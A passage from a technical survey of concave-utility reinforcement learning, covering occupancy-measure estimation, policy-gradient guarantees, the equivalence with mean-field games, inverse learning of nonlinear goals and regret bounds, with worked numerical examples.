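Kumar and colleagues suggest using the same runs to estimate both the shadow reward and $Q$, so that a general utility needs no extra data. This introduces a bias. Suppose the agent imitates an expert who goes left 80% of the time, $F$ is minus the squared distance, and each update uses a single run. If the agent went left, its estimated share for the left room is 0.9 against a target of 0.72, so the room gets a reward of −0.36. If it went right, the share is 0.9 against a target of 0.18, and the reward is −1.44. The update always discourages what the agent has just done, but it discourages going right four times as strongly. On average it pushes $p$ towards 1, wherever $p$ is. With $N$ runs per update, this error gets a weight of $1/N$, and the average update is zero at

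$$p=0.8+\frac{0.3}{N-1},$$

which is 0.83 for ten runs. Using separate runs for the two estimates removes the bias for the squared distance, because its gradient is linear in $d$. For entropy some bias remains.

Counting is also hopeless in large state spaces, so Kumar and colleagues propose a running estimate that they update after every step:

$$d(s_t)\leftarrow d(s_t)+\eta\,\big[\mu(s_t)+\gamma\,d(s_{t+1})-d(s_t)\big].$$

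This seems to be a mistake, although it resembles the standard way of learning a value function. The value of a state depends on the states that follow it, whereas its occupancy depends on the states that come before. In the two-room example, no run starts in a room and each room leads only to itself, so the estimate $d$ for a room converges to the solution of $d=0.9\,d$, which is zero under every policy. The paper contains no experiments that might have exposed the problem. The backward direction of the flow constraints is also a good reason to doubt Kumar and colleagues' argument that occupancies should be no harder to estimate than $Q$.

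### A gradient from returns alone

Zhang and colleagues had written down the same chain rule in 2020 but thought it impractical, because estimates of distributions over large spaces converge slowly. They avoid estimating $d_\theta$ by using the concave version of the Fenchel conjugate, $F^*(z)=\min_d\,[z\cdot d-F(d)]$, where $z$ is a candidate reward function. Write $J(\theta;z)$ for the return under the reward $z$. Their variational policy gradient theorem is

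$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta)=\lim_{\delta\to0^+}\arg\max_x\min_z\Big\{J(\theta;z)+\delta\,x\cdot\nabla_\theta J(\theta;z)-F^*(z)-\frac\delta2\|x\|^2\Big\}.$$

We can see why it holds by treating $x$ as a direction in which to move the parameters. For small $\delta$, the first two terms are the return under $z$ after a move of $\delta x$. Subtracting $F^*(z)$ and minimising over $z$ gives the utility after the move, which is about $F(d_\theta)+\delta\,x\cdot\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta)$. The last term penalises the length of $x$, so the best $x$ is exactly the gradient.

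Apart from $F^*$, the formula contains only ordinary returns and policy gradients, which the agent can estimate from its runs. With $n$ runs, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhang and colleagues tested the estimator on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and the direction of the estimated gradient converged to the true one for several utilities. They also tested a penalty for entering costly states on the same grid. The agent earned the most reward and hit the most obstacles without the penalty, and earned the least and hit the fewest with the largest penalty weight they tried.

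However, each gradient requires solving a saddle-point problem, and $z$ still has an entry for each state-action pair. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* calls the procedure complex, and later work has mostly returned to the chain rule.

### Why there need be no bad local optima

The utility $F(d_\theta)$ is generally not concave in $\theta$, so gradient ascent might stop at a poor local maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the map from parameters to occupancy measures is one-to-one, both sets are convex, and a small change in $d$ never requires a large change in $\theta$. More exactly, moving $d$ by some distance must never require moving $\theta$ by more than $\ell$ times that distance. The argument has four steps:

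1. Let $\Delta=F(d^*)-F(d_\theta)$ be the current shortfall, and draw a straight line from $d_\theta$ to the optimum $d^*$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy produces each point on the line.
2. Because $F$ is concave, moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line increases it by at least $\alpha\Delta$.
3. In terms of the parameters, this move covers a distance of at most $\alpha\ell D$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of occupancy measures.
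4. The slope at $\theta$ in the best direction is therefore at least $\Delta/(\ell D)$, which is zero only at the optimum.

"Hidden convexity" provides this. The straight line in $d$ usually corresponds to a curve in policy space. In the six-state environment from earlier, two policies reached each end state equally often, but averaging them state by state lowered the entropy. The curve between them passes through the policy from the recovery formula, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, and the entropy stays at its maximum along the whole curve.

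The argument also gives a rate. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, a step of size $1/L$ gains at least $\alpha\Delta-L(\alpha\ell D)^2$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Choosing the best $\alpha$ each time leads to

$$F(d^*)-F(d_{\theta_k})\le\frac{4L\ell^2D^2}{k+1}$$

after $k$ steps. If $F$ is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Zhang and colleagues point out that a general utility can therefore be easier to optimise than an ordinary return, which has no curvature. All of this assumes exact gradients. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same line through the polytope to analyse policy gradients for constrained problems.

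### When the assumptions fail

If the policy is a table with a separate probability for every state-action pair, the assumptions hold as long as every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Most environments don't satisfy this condition. Suppose an agent can stop for no reward or enter a second room, where one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives -1. The agent currently never enters, and would take the worse action if it did. Because it never enters, its policy inside the room doesn't affect its return, so the gradient there is zero. Entering would lower its return as long as that policy is bad, so the agent keeps stopping. If some runs started in the second room, it would learn the better action and then start to enter.

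Most practical policies are softmax policies, which give each action a score and choose it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method*, note that softmax policies violate the one-to-one condition, because adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. They instead assume a one-to-one match only between nearby parameters and nearby occupancy measures, still with a single bound $\ell$ for all $\theta$. Even this weaker condition fails near deterministic policies. In the two-room example, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.002 requires changing $\theta$ by 0.69, while the same increase at $p=0.5$ requires a change of 0.004.

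A network too small to represent every policy causes a different problem. Suppose that in the six-state environment the network can't distinguish the two middle states, so that $b=c$. The agent can always reach the top end state, or always the bottom one, but it can't reach each half the time. The achievable occupancy measures no longer form a convex set, and step 1 of the argument fails. If the reward is 1 at the top, 0.9 at the bottom and 0 at the centre, then "always bottom" is a local maximum, because any small change to the policy sends the agent to the centre more often.

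For tabular policies, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods*, found a bound that doesn't use the inverse map. As in the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, concavity implies that the shortfall is at most the extra return that a best response would earn under the frozen shadow reward. That is a question about ordinary reinforcement learning, where earlier work had already bounded the extra return by a multiple of the gradient. Together these facts give

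$$F(d^*)-F(d_\theta)\le\kappa(\theta)\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,\langle\bar\pi-\pi_\theta,\nabla_\pi F(d_\theta)\rangle,\qquad \kappa(\theta)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\max_s\frac{d_{\text{br}}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $d_{\text{br}}$ is the occupancy measure of the best response and $\mu$ is the starting distribution. The trouble with unvisited starting states remains, since $\kappa$ is infinite if the best response visits a state where no run starts. Even with 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, it can be as large as about 9,000. And unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, $\kappa$ changes during training because the shadow reward does.

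### Reducing the noise

Gradients estimated from a few runs are noisy. Variance-reduced methods save data by reusing the previous estimate. They use one set of runs to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the last step, then add that change to the old estimate. Much of the noise cancels in the difference. But the runs come from only one of the two policies, current or previous, so the method has to reweight them to estimate the other policy's gradient, and the weights can become very large if the policies differ much.

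Zhang, Ni and colleagues therefore limit the length of each step. Their method needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples to find a nearly stationary policy. If $F$ is concave and the policy class satisfies their local condition, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, note that the method also requires large batches of runs. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* achieves the same rates without large batches by normalising the gradient, so that the gradient's size doesn't affect the step length.

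### Large state spaces

Both of these methods count visits. To handle more states, *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* also proposes fitting the occupancy measure by regression, minimising the squared error averaged over the starting distribution. If every run starts in the same state, this error measures the estimate's accuracy only in that state. In the two-room example, it would cover the start state's share of 0.1 but not the shares of the rooms.

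Squared error is a poor criterion here in any case. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on global optimality, gives the example of a policy that visits all states equally often and an estimate that doubles the probability of half the states and assigns zero to the rest. With 10,000 states, the average squared error is only $10^{-8}$, although half the probability is in the wrong place. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable, rules out this estimate as soon as the agent visits a state that was assigned zero probability.

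Their algorithm, PG-OMA, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a sample of visited states.
2. Fit a model of the state distribution, such as a neural network, by maximum likelihood. Multiply it by the policy's action probabilities to estimate $d(s,a)$.
3. Compute the shadow reward from this estimate, but only for the state-action pairs that occur in the runs used in the next step.
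4. Estimate the ordinary policy gradient for this reward from a new batch of runs, and update the policy.

If the model has $m$ parameters and can represent the true distribution, about $m/\varepsilon^2$ independent samples bring the total error in the occupancies below $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states. The constants are large, so for $m=100$ and an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 95 million samples per estimate, even if we set the constants that describe the model class to 1. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best utility takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^4$ samples in total. That result also needs the local one-to-one condition on the policy class, which Barakat and colleagues call a strong assumption. They say it holds for tabular policies, but a large state space rules those out.

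In the experiments, agents on a 10 × 10 grid had to reach separate goals with the help of expert demonstrations. The utility was the return minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the expert. Adding agents multiplies the number of joint states, and Barakat and colleagues compared PG-OMA with counting at three sizes, using five random seeds:

| Joint states | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | counting does relatively well |
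| 1,000 | PG-OMA clearly better |
| 10,000 | PG-OMA clearly better |

PG-OMA also worked with imperfect demonstrations. In a continuous navigation task, it beat a count-based method that divided the space into cells. The hardest test was a battle in the video game StarCraft II, with three units against four. Counting was intractable there, so PG-OMA was tested without a comparison. Barakat and colleagues describe these tests as a proof of concept and don't claim that PG-OMA beats methods designed for imitation. The results show that a fitted model of the occupancy measure can replace a table of counts, but they don't show how accurate the fitted shadow rewards were.

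Lin and colleagues use another estimator, which is consistent with the backward direction of the flow. They estimate the policy's expected features by regression on stored data and add confidence bounds so that the agent can explore efficiently.

### Existing algorithms as local steps

Milosevic and Scherf argue that standard actor-critic algorithms can optimise nonlinear utilities with little change. These algorithms train a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of its values (the critic). Two widely used ones, TRPO and PPO, improve the policy according to the current values but discourage large changes. Milosevic and Scherf interpret this as mirror descent on the occupancy polytope:

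$$d_{k+1}=\arg\max_d\ \langle\nabla F(d_k),\,d-d_k\rangle-\frac1\eta\,D(d\,\|\,d_k).$$

Here $D$ is approximately the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the visited states. This term keeps the policy close to the point where the shadow reward is valid. Without it, the solution would be a best response at a corner of the polytope. The update uses $F$ only through its gradient at $d_k$, so the algorithm works the same way whether or not $F$ is linear. Q-learning instead looks for the optimal policy for a given reward, which for a frozen shadow reward is the best response rather than the optimum of $F$.

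Milosevic and Scherf add that neural network policies make even ordinary return nonconcave in the parameters, so a nonlinear utility doesn't change the kind of problem these algorithms solve. This is a fair point about optimisation, but it leaves out the effort of estimating the shadow reward, which is negligible in their own example, a 5 × 5 grid. In that example, two policies had to visit different states while their mixture stayed within 0.1 bits of a given policy's visits. A method that measures step size by the change in occupancies, rather than in parameters, came close to the optimum.

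### When the utility itself is wrong

So far the designer has known $F$ exactly. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues suppose that the cost used in training, $f_\xi$, depends on parameters $\xi$ that may be different after deployment. They look for the policy that does best in the worst case within a set $\Xi$ of plausible values:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\xi\in\Xi}f_\xi(d_\theta).$$

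If $\Xi$ contains a single value, this is the ordinary general-utility problem. If $\xi$ is a list of multipliers, it is the game for constrained problems from the previous section.

Their first algorithm repeatedly searches for the worst $\xi$ and takes one policy gradient step against it. It provably approaches a stationary point if $f_\xi$ is strongly concave in $\xi$, which makes the worst case unique. Without strong concavity, the worst case can jump. Suppose the goal is to explore in two independent features, and the cost is minus the amount of exploration in the less explored one. If the features' scales may drift to $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the cost is $-\min(\xi_1^2,\xi_2^2)$ for a policy that explores both equally. This cost is 0 at $(1,0)$ and at $(0,1)$ but −0.25 halfway between them, so both ends are worst cases, and an algorithm that follows the worst case can switch back and forth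 between them.

The second algorithm handles such cases by penalising large changes in $\theta$ and $\xi$ from their last values, and by computing each gradient at a point one step ahead. It also converges to a stationary point if the joint update never points away from at least one solution, but this condition is hard to check in advance.

Liu and colleagues tested the first algorithm by fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a very small language model, to be helpful within a safety limit. The cost fell and then levelled off. However, that cost is linear in both $d$ and $\xi$, so the experiment doesn't involve a nonlinear utility or meet the theorem's strong concavity condition. The second algorithm also levelled off on a small synthetic task with the exploration cost. The reported curves show only convergence during training, not whether the robust policies do better than ordinary ones once the utility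 has changed.

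## Why is concave-utility reinforcement learning a mean-field game?

Most of the methods so far hold the shadow reward fixed while improving the policy, then recompute it. This is an approximation for a single agent, because the reward depends on the agent's own policy. It would be exact if the reward depended instead on the distribution of a huge crowd, which no single member can noticeably change. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) formalised this observation in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* by proving that maximising a concave utility is equivalent to finding an equilibrium of a game between infinitely many identical agents.

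### Games with an infinite crowd

In a mean-field game, each player's reward depends on the other players only through their distribution. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced such games in the mid-2000s, as did Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé. Instead of tracking every player, the theory studies one representative player who faces the crowd. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, split this into two conditions:

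- The representative player's policy is a best response to the crowd's distribution.
- If everyone follows that policy, the result is that same distribution.

One of their examples is a beach with an ice-cream stall. Everyone wants to put their towel near the stall but away from other people, so a player at position $a$ gets the reward $-|a-a_{\text{stall}}|-\log\xi(a)$, where $\xi(a)$ is the density of towels there. At equilibrium every position gives the same reward, so the density is proportional to $e^{-|a-a_{\text{stall}}|}$. If the beach has length 1 and the stall is at one end, the density falls from 1.58 at the stall to 0.58 at the far end.

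Real crowds are finite, so a mean-field game only approximates them. According to Carmona and Laurière's *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the approximation requires many interchangeable players, each with little influence on the others. Averages over $N$ independent players then have an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. For example, if 100 people each choose between two rooms by flipping a coin, the share on the left typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points. Geist and colleagues' theorem does not depend on this approximation, because its crowd only describes the occupancy measure of a single policy.

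### The theorem and its proof

Their game keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of the original problem. When the crowd has occupancy measure $d$, the reward is the shadow reward at $d$:

$$R(s,a,d)=\frac{\partial F(d)}{\partial d(s,a)}.$$

A member who follows $\pi'$ while everyone else follows $\pi$ earns $\langle R(\cdot,d_\pi),d_{\pi'}\rangle$. The theorem states that, for a concave and differentiable $F$, a policy maximises $F(d_\pi)$ if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of this game. The proof has three steps:

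1. We saw earlier that if $\pi$ maximises $F(d_\pi)$, then $\langle\nabla F(d_\pi),d'-d_\pi\rangle\le0$ for every $d'$ in the occupancy polytope. Conversely, if this holds for every $d'$, concavity ensures that $F(d')\le F(d_\pi)$.
2. Every $d'$ in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy $\pi'$, and the gradient is the game's reward. The condition is therefore $\langle R(\cdot,d_\pi),d_{\pi'}\rangle\le\langle R(\cdot,d_\pi),d_\pi\rangle$ for every $\pi'$.
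3. The left side is what a member earns by deviating, and the right side is what the others earn. So no member can gain by deviating, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-room example with entropy as the utility, members of the crowd get less reward in a room when more of them go there. When most go left, anyone on the left would have got more reward on the right. When the crowd splits evenly, both rooms give the same reward and nobody gains by switching. The crowd stays evenly split because the left room's reward would fall if more members went left.

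### Which games arise this way

A mean-field game corresponds to a utility only if its reward is the gradient of some function $F$, called the potential. Games with this property are called potential games. If $F$ is smooth, an extra member in state $x$ changes the reward in state $y$ by as much as an extra member in $y$ changes the reward in $x$.

Rock-paper-scissors against a crowd lacks this symmetry. A player who chooses rock earns the share of the crowd playing scissors minus the share playing paper, and similarly for the other choices. More scissors players raise the reward for rock, while more rock players lower the reward for scissors. The game has an equilibrium in which the crowd divides equally among the three choices, but no $F$ has these rewards as its gradient.

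The theorem also requires that the crowd doesn't affect the transition probabilities. It doesn't cover a game in which people walk more slowly through a dense crowd, because the set of achievable occupancy measures would then depend on the crowd.

Concavity has its own counterpart in game theory. A game is monotone if, for any two distributions $d$ and $d'$,

$$\langle d-d',\ R(\cdot,d)-R(\cdot,d')\rangle\le0.$$

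In a monotone game, rewards roughly fall where the population grows. Geist and colleagues prove that a potential game is monotone exactly when $F$ is concave. If $F$ is strictly concave, all equilibria have the same occupancy measure.

Without monotonicity, an equilibrium can be the worst outcome. Suppose the members like company, and each room pays the share of the crowd in it, so that $F(d)=\tfrac12\sum_s d(s)^2$. Everyone going left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going right. The even split is one too, since the rooms then pay the same, but it has the lowest utility of all. (Rock-paper-scissors is monotone without having a potential, so neither property implies the other.)

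### An equilibrium is not a planner's optimum

Selfish players reach an optimum here, but they don't in every game with a crowd of players. In the crowd version of the prisoner's dilemma that Laurière and colleagues describe, a player earns $4c-1$ by cooperating and $4c$ by defecting, where $c$ is the share of cooperators. Defecting always yields 1 more, so everyone defects and earns 0, although they would all earn 3 if everyone cooperated.

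This is consistent with the theorem, because only the difference between the two rewards affects a player's choice, and that difference is the gradient of a potential, the share of defectors. The equilibrium maximises this potential, which doesn't measure the players' welfare.

Finding the policy with the highest average reward is a different problem, called mean-field control. As Carmona and Laurière explain, a single controller in that problem accounts for how the policy changes the crowd, whereas a player in a mean-field game takes the crowd as given. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) measures the gap between the two as the ratio of the social cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest cost a planner can achieve.

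Confusing the two problems can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent imitates an expert who goes left 80% of the time, and $F$ is minus the squared distance between their state occupancies. The equilibrium is $p=0.8$, which matches the expert. A planner who maximised the members' average shadow reward, $\langle d,\nabla F(d)\rangle$, would choose $p=0.65$, because members would then visit the left room less often than the expert does, which gives it a shadow reward of 0.27 per step, and most members would still go there and receive it. For entropy the two answers agree, because the average shadow reward is the entropy minus 1.

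Mean-field control can still be a case of convex reinforcement learning. Geist and colleagues point out that the utility can be the average reward itself, $F(d)=\langle d,R(\cdot,d)\rangle$, although this function may not be concave.

### How far is a policy from equilibrium?

Game theorists measure the distance from equilibrium by exploitability, the most that one member could gain by deviating:

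$$\phi(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \langle R(\cdot,d_\pi),\,d_{\pi'}-d_\pi\rangle.$$

Exploitability is the same quantity that bounded the shortfall in the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It is useful because its minimum is always zero, while the highest achievable value of $F$ is usually unknown. Computing it requires an extra best response for each policy evaluated.

Geist and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. If $\Delta$ is the shortfall in utility, $\beta$ the smoothness constant of $F$ and $D$ the diameter of the occupancy polytope, then

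$$\phi(\pi)\le\Delta+D\sqrt{2\beta\Delta}.$$

Because of the square root, a policy can be nearly optimal and still have noticeable exploitability. In the two-room example, the entropy at $p=0.6$ is only 0.018 below the maximum, but the exploitability is 0.219.

### Learning the equilibrium

If the whole crowd repeatedly switches to a best response, it can keep moving back and forth, as the agent in the two-room example did without averaging. Laurière and colleagues report that such oscillations are common, even in monotone games.

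Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, avoids this by having players respond to the average of all past crowds. Geist and colleagues show that fictitious play in a potential game is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Hazan and colleagues' exploration method uses that algorithm, so it is a form of fictitious play.

The connection led to the first convergence rate for fictitious play in mean-field games with discrete iterations. After $T$ iterations, exploitability is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, as earlier work on a continuous-time version had conjectured. The proof assumes a smooth concave potential and uses Frank-Wolfe steps of about $2/t$, which give recent crowds more weight than a plain average does. With equal weights, the same argument gives a rate that is slower by a logarithmic factor.

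Online mirror descent doesn't need best responses. It keeps a running total $Q$ for each state-action pair and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of the current policy and freeze the shadow reward there.
2. Compute the value of each action under this reward if the agent follows the current policy afterwards, and add $\alpha$ times that value to the total.
3. Choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

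In the two-room example with entropy, the reward per step is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher in the right room than in the left, and the difference in total reward from the start state is 9 times that. One iteration therefore multiplies $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $1-9\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the value Geist and colleagues used in their experiments, an agent starting at $p=0.9$ reaches $p=0.70$ after 10 iterations and $0.58$ after 20. With $\alpha$ above $\tfrac29$, $p$ overshoots $\tfrac12$ by more each iteration and never converges.

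The original convergence proof covers only an idealised version in continuous time, where overshooting can't occur. Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, closed this gap with a variant called MD-CURL, for episodes of fixed length and known transition probabilities. At each iteration it maximises the return under the frozen shadow reward, minus a penalty for changing the action probabilities. Working backwards from the last step of the episode gives the exact solution

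$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\tau\tilde Q_k(s,a)},$$

separately for each time step. Online mirror descent has the same form, but its action values assume that the agent will follow the old policy afterwards. In MD-CURL, $\tilde Q_k$ already includes the agent's improved later choices and the penalties for them. The best of the first $K$ policies is then within order $1/\sqrt K$ of the optimum, provided the gradient of $F$ is bounded (so entropy needs smoothing). In Moreno and colleagues' experiments, MD-CURL performed as well as online mirror descent.

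Geist and colleagues compared fictitious play with online mirror descent in a small grid of four connected rooms, where the agent starts in a corner. They tested four goals: maximizing entropy, matching a target distribution, earning reward with a penalty for entering costly areas, and balancing three rewards. Fictitious play ran for 300 iterations, and online mirror descent used about the same number of policy evaluations. Online mirror descent improved both utility and exploitability much faster. On the entropy goal, the two methods reached almost identical final utilities, but online mirror descent had much lower exploitability and visited the grid visibly more evenly.

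The target distribution consisted of separate squares, which no agent can visit without crossing the space between them. The best achievable divergence was therefore unknown, and exploitability was the only direct measure of how close each method came to the optimum. The experiments used a known environment and exact occupancy measures, so they don't show how the methods compare when the agent must estimate its occupancy measure. *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) solved games with hundreds of billions of states, and online mirror descent again converged much faster than fictitious play.

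### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. The standard approach accepts a reward if no action is better than the expert's choices, which means the expert must be optimal for the expected return. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, show that this condition can exclude the true reward when the expert has a nonlinear goal.

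In one example, a ship's captain can sail to port A for a reward of 10, to port B for 5, or to port C for 1. The route to A passes dangerous waters, which carry a penalty of 100. A perfect navigator would go to A, but this captain is tired, expects to make mistakes, and takes a safer route to B. The standard method would not recover the true rewards from any amount of data, because sailing to B is not optimal under those rewards.

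One way to model such limits is to charge the agent for departing from an effortless habit:

$$F(d)=\langle r,d\rangle-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{habit}}).$$

Suppose that in the two-room example the left room gives a reward of 1 per step, the habit is to choose each room with equal probability, and $\lambda=1$. If the objective depends only on the states visited, the best policy goes left 73% of the time. The standard method assumes that an agent who sometimes goes each way must find both equally good, so it rejects the true reward, which is given only in the left room.

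Çelikok and colleagues use the mean-field game to search a wider class of rewards, $R(s,a,d)$, which can depend on the occupancy measure. They accept a reward if the expert's exploitability under it is zero. The true shadow reward passes this test, since it is equal in the two rooms at $p=0.73$. But the test evaluates $R$ only at the expert's own occupancy measure, so many other rewards also pass, including one that is zero everywhere and one belonging to an agent that imitates someone who goes left 73% of the time. These rewards predict different behaviour in new situations. If the left room's reward doubled, the agent with the habit would go left 88% of the time, while the imitator would still go left 73% of the time. Choosing between them requires assumptions about the form of the utility.

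If exploitability is smooth and convex in the parameters of the candidate rewards, finding an acceptable reward becomes a game between a player who chooses the parameters and a deviating agent. If the expert's policy is also known exactly, an existing algorithm brings the expert's exploitability below $\varepsilon$ within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. When the policy is estimated from a finite dataset, Çelikok and colleagues have no guarantee that the accepted rewards resemble the right ones, even if the estimate is accurate.

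A small change to the two-room example shows the difficulty. Suppose the expert goes right once in 1,000 runs on average. A dataset of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no run in which the expert goes right. The estimated policy is then "always left", which is off by only 0.001 in $p$. Yet it is consistent with any reward that makes the left room at least as good as the right, even though the true policy is consistent only with rewards that make the two rooms equally good at the expert's occupancy measure.

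## How quickly can an agent learn such a goal while acting?

Most of the guarantees so far concern the agent's policy at the end of training. An agent that learns while acting also performs worse than it could during learning, and regret is the sum of those losses. A nonlinear goal has two natural definitions of regret, which can give completely different results.

### Two kinds of regret

The first definition applies the goal to everything the agent has accumulated in one long stream of experience. If step $t$ yields a vector of outcomes $v_t$ and the goal is a concave function $g$ of the average outcomes, the regret after $T$ steps is

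$$g^*-g\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T v_t\Big),$$

where $g^*$ is the best achievable long-run value. The second definition divides the experience into episodes, evaluates each episode's policy by its own occupancy measure, and adds up the shortfalls:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big[F(d^*)-F(d_{\pi_k})\big].$$

Suppose the goal in the two-room example is entropy, and the agent goes left in odd episodes and right in even ones. Its pooled visits are balanced, so the first kind of regret disappears. But each policy has an entropy of 0.325 instead of 0.949, so the second kind grows by 0.624 every episode.

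Because $F$ is concave, the shortfall of the average occupancy measure is at most the average of the individual shortfalls. An agent with low summed regret therefore also does well on its pooled visits, apart from sampling noise.

### Concave goals without states

The simplest case is a bandit problem, which has no states. The agent repeatedly chooses one of $m$ options, called arms, and learns about an arm only by trying it. In *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, Agrawal and Devanur (2014) let each arm yield a random vector of $d$ outcomes and apply a concave function to the average of these vectors over time. If one arm yields $(1,0)$, another $(0,1)$, and the goal is to maximize the smaller of the two average outcomes, the agent should use both arms equally often.

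Their algorithm extends a standard method for ordinary bandits, which keeps a confidence interval for each arm and acts as if the most favourable values were true. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$L\,\|\mathbf 1_d\|\sqrt{\frac mT\ln\frac{mTd}{\delta}}.$$

Here $L$ limits how steep the goal is, and $\|\mathbf 1_d\|$ is the length of a vector of $d$ ones. For a single outcome and $L=1$, this is the ordinary bandit problem, and the bound matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The nonlinearity therefore doesn't slow down learning as $T$ grows. But it adds computation to each decision, because the direct version of the algorithm solves a convex optimisation problem at every step. Agrawal and Devanur give another version, based on Frank-Wolfe, that needs much less computation and has regret larger only by a constant factor.

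### When switching takes time

A bandit learner can switch arms immediately, but an agent in an environment with states may need several steps to reach the state it wants. Cheung (2019) studies this problem in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives*. An earlier preprint, *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019), contains a detailed analysis.

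The agent gets a vector of $K$ outcomes at each step and doesn't know the transition probabilities or the average outcomes. It can reach any state from any other, so the diameter $D$ (the longest expected travel time between two states) is finite. The benchmark $g^*$ is the highest value of $g$ over all long-run occupancy measures. No strategy can beat $g^*$ in expectation by more than $2L\|\mathbf 1_K\|D/T$.

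One of Cheung's examples, reduced to two objectives, has two stations with a midpoint between them. Each step spent staying at station A yields $(1,0)$, and each step at station B yields $(0,1)$. Walking from one to the other takes two steps, which yield nothing. The goal is

$$g(w)=1-\tfrac12\big(|w_1-\tfrac12|+|w_2-\tfrac12|\big),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the average outcomes. The benchmark is 1, for half the time at each station and none spent walking. If the agent walks for a share $m$ of the time and its shares at the two stations differ by $\delta$, its regret is $\tfrac12\max(m,|\delta|)$.

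No stationary policy reaches the benchmark. The recovery formula turns the ideal occupancy measure into the policy "stay where you are", under which the agent never leaves the first station and has a regret of 0.5. If the agent instead leaves a station with probability $q>0$ at each step and picks a direction at random at the midpoint, its long-run regret is $q/(1+q)$, which is 0.091 for $q=0.1$ and 0.0099 for $q=0.01$. A smaller $q$ lowers the long-run regret, but the agent then takes longer to balance its visits.

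A strategy that keeps track of time can do better. If the agent stays at each station for a fixed number of steps before walking to the other, its regret depends on the length of the stay:

| Steps per stay | Share of time walking | Highest regret between steps 5,000 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.083 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.100 |

The agent wastes time walking if its stays are short, but neglects one station if they are long. If it knew it would be judged only at step 10,000, it could walk once, halfway through, and end with a regret of about 0.0001, but its regret at step 5,000 would be 0.5. Cheung requires low regret at every time because the agent doesn't know when it will have to stop. The best length of stay then grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, and the regret falls as $1/\sqrt t$. Cheung proves that no strategy, even one that knows all the transition probabilities,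 can beat this rate in such an environment.

With an ordinary reward this trade-off does not arise, because the agent can settle into the best loop and stay there.

### Controlling the switches

Cheung's algorithm, TOC-UCRL2, combines Frank-Wolfe with UCRL2, the method for unknown environments that Zahavy and colleagues used in their game. It divides time into phases:

1. Use the gradient of $g$ at the current average outcome to give each state-action pair a reward.
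2. Find the best policy for this reward in the most favourable environment that is consistent with the data.
3. Follow the policy. After every step, compute the new gradient and add its distance from the gradient in step 1 to a running total.
4. Start a new phase when the total exceeds a threshold $Q$, or when the visits to some state-action pair during the phase equal all its earlier visits.

The threshold keeps the agent from switching too often or too rarely. If the agent recomputed the gradient and planned exactly at every step, it would leave a station as soon as the other fell behind, and would spend about half its time walking. Cheung proves that with $Q=0$ the regret never shrinks in some environments. Without a threshold, only the rule about visits would end a phase, so the number of phases would grow only as $\log T$ and the agent would switch too rarely.

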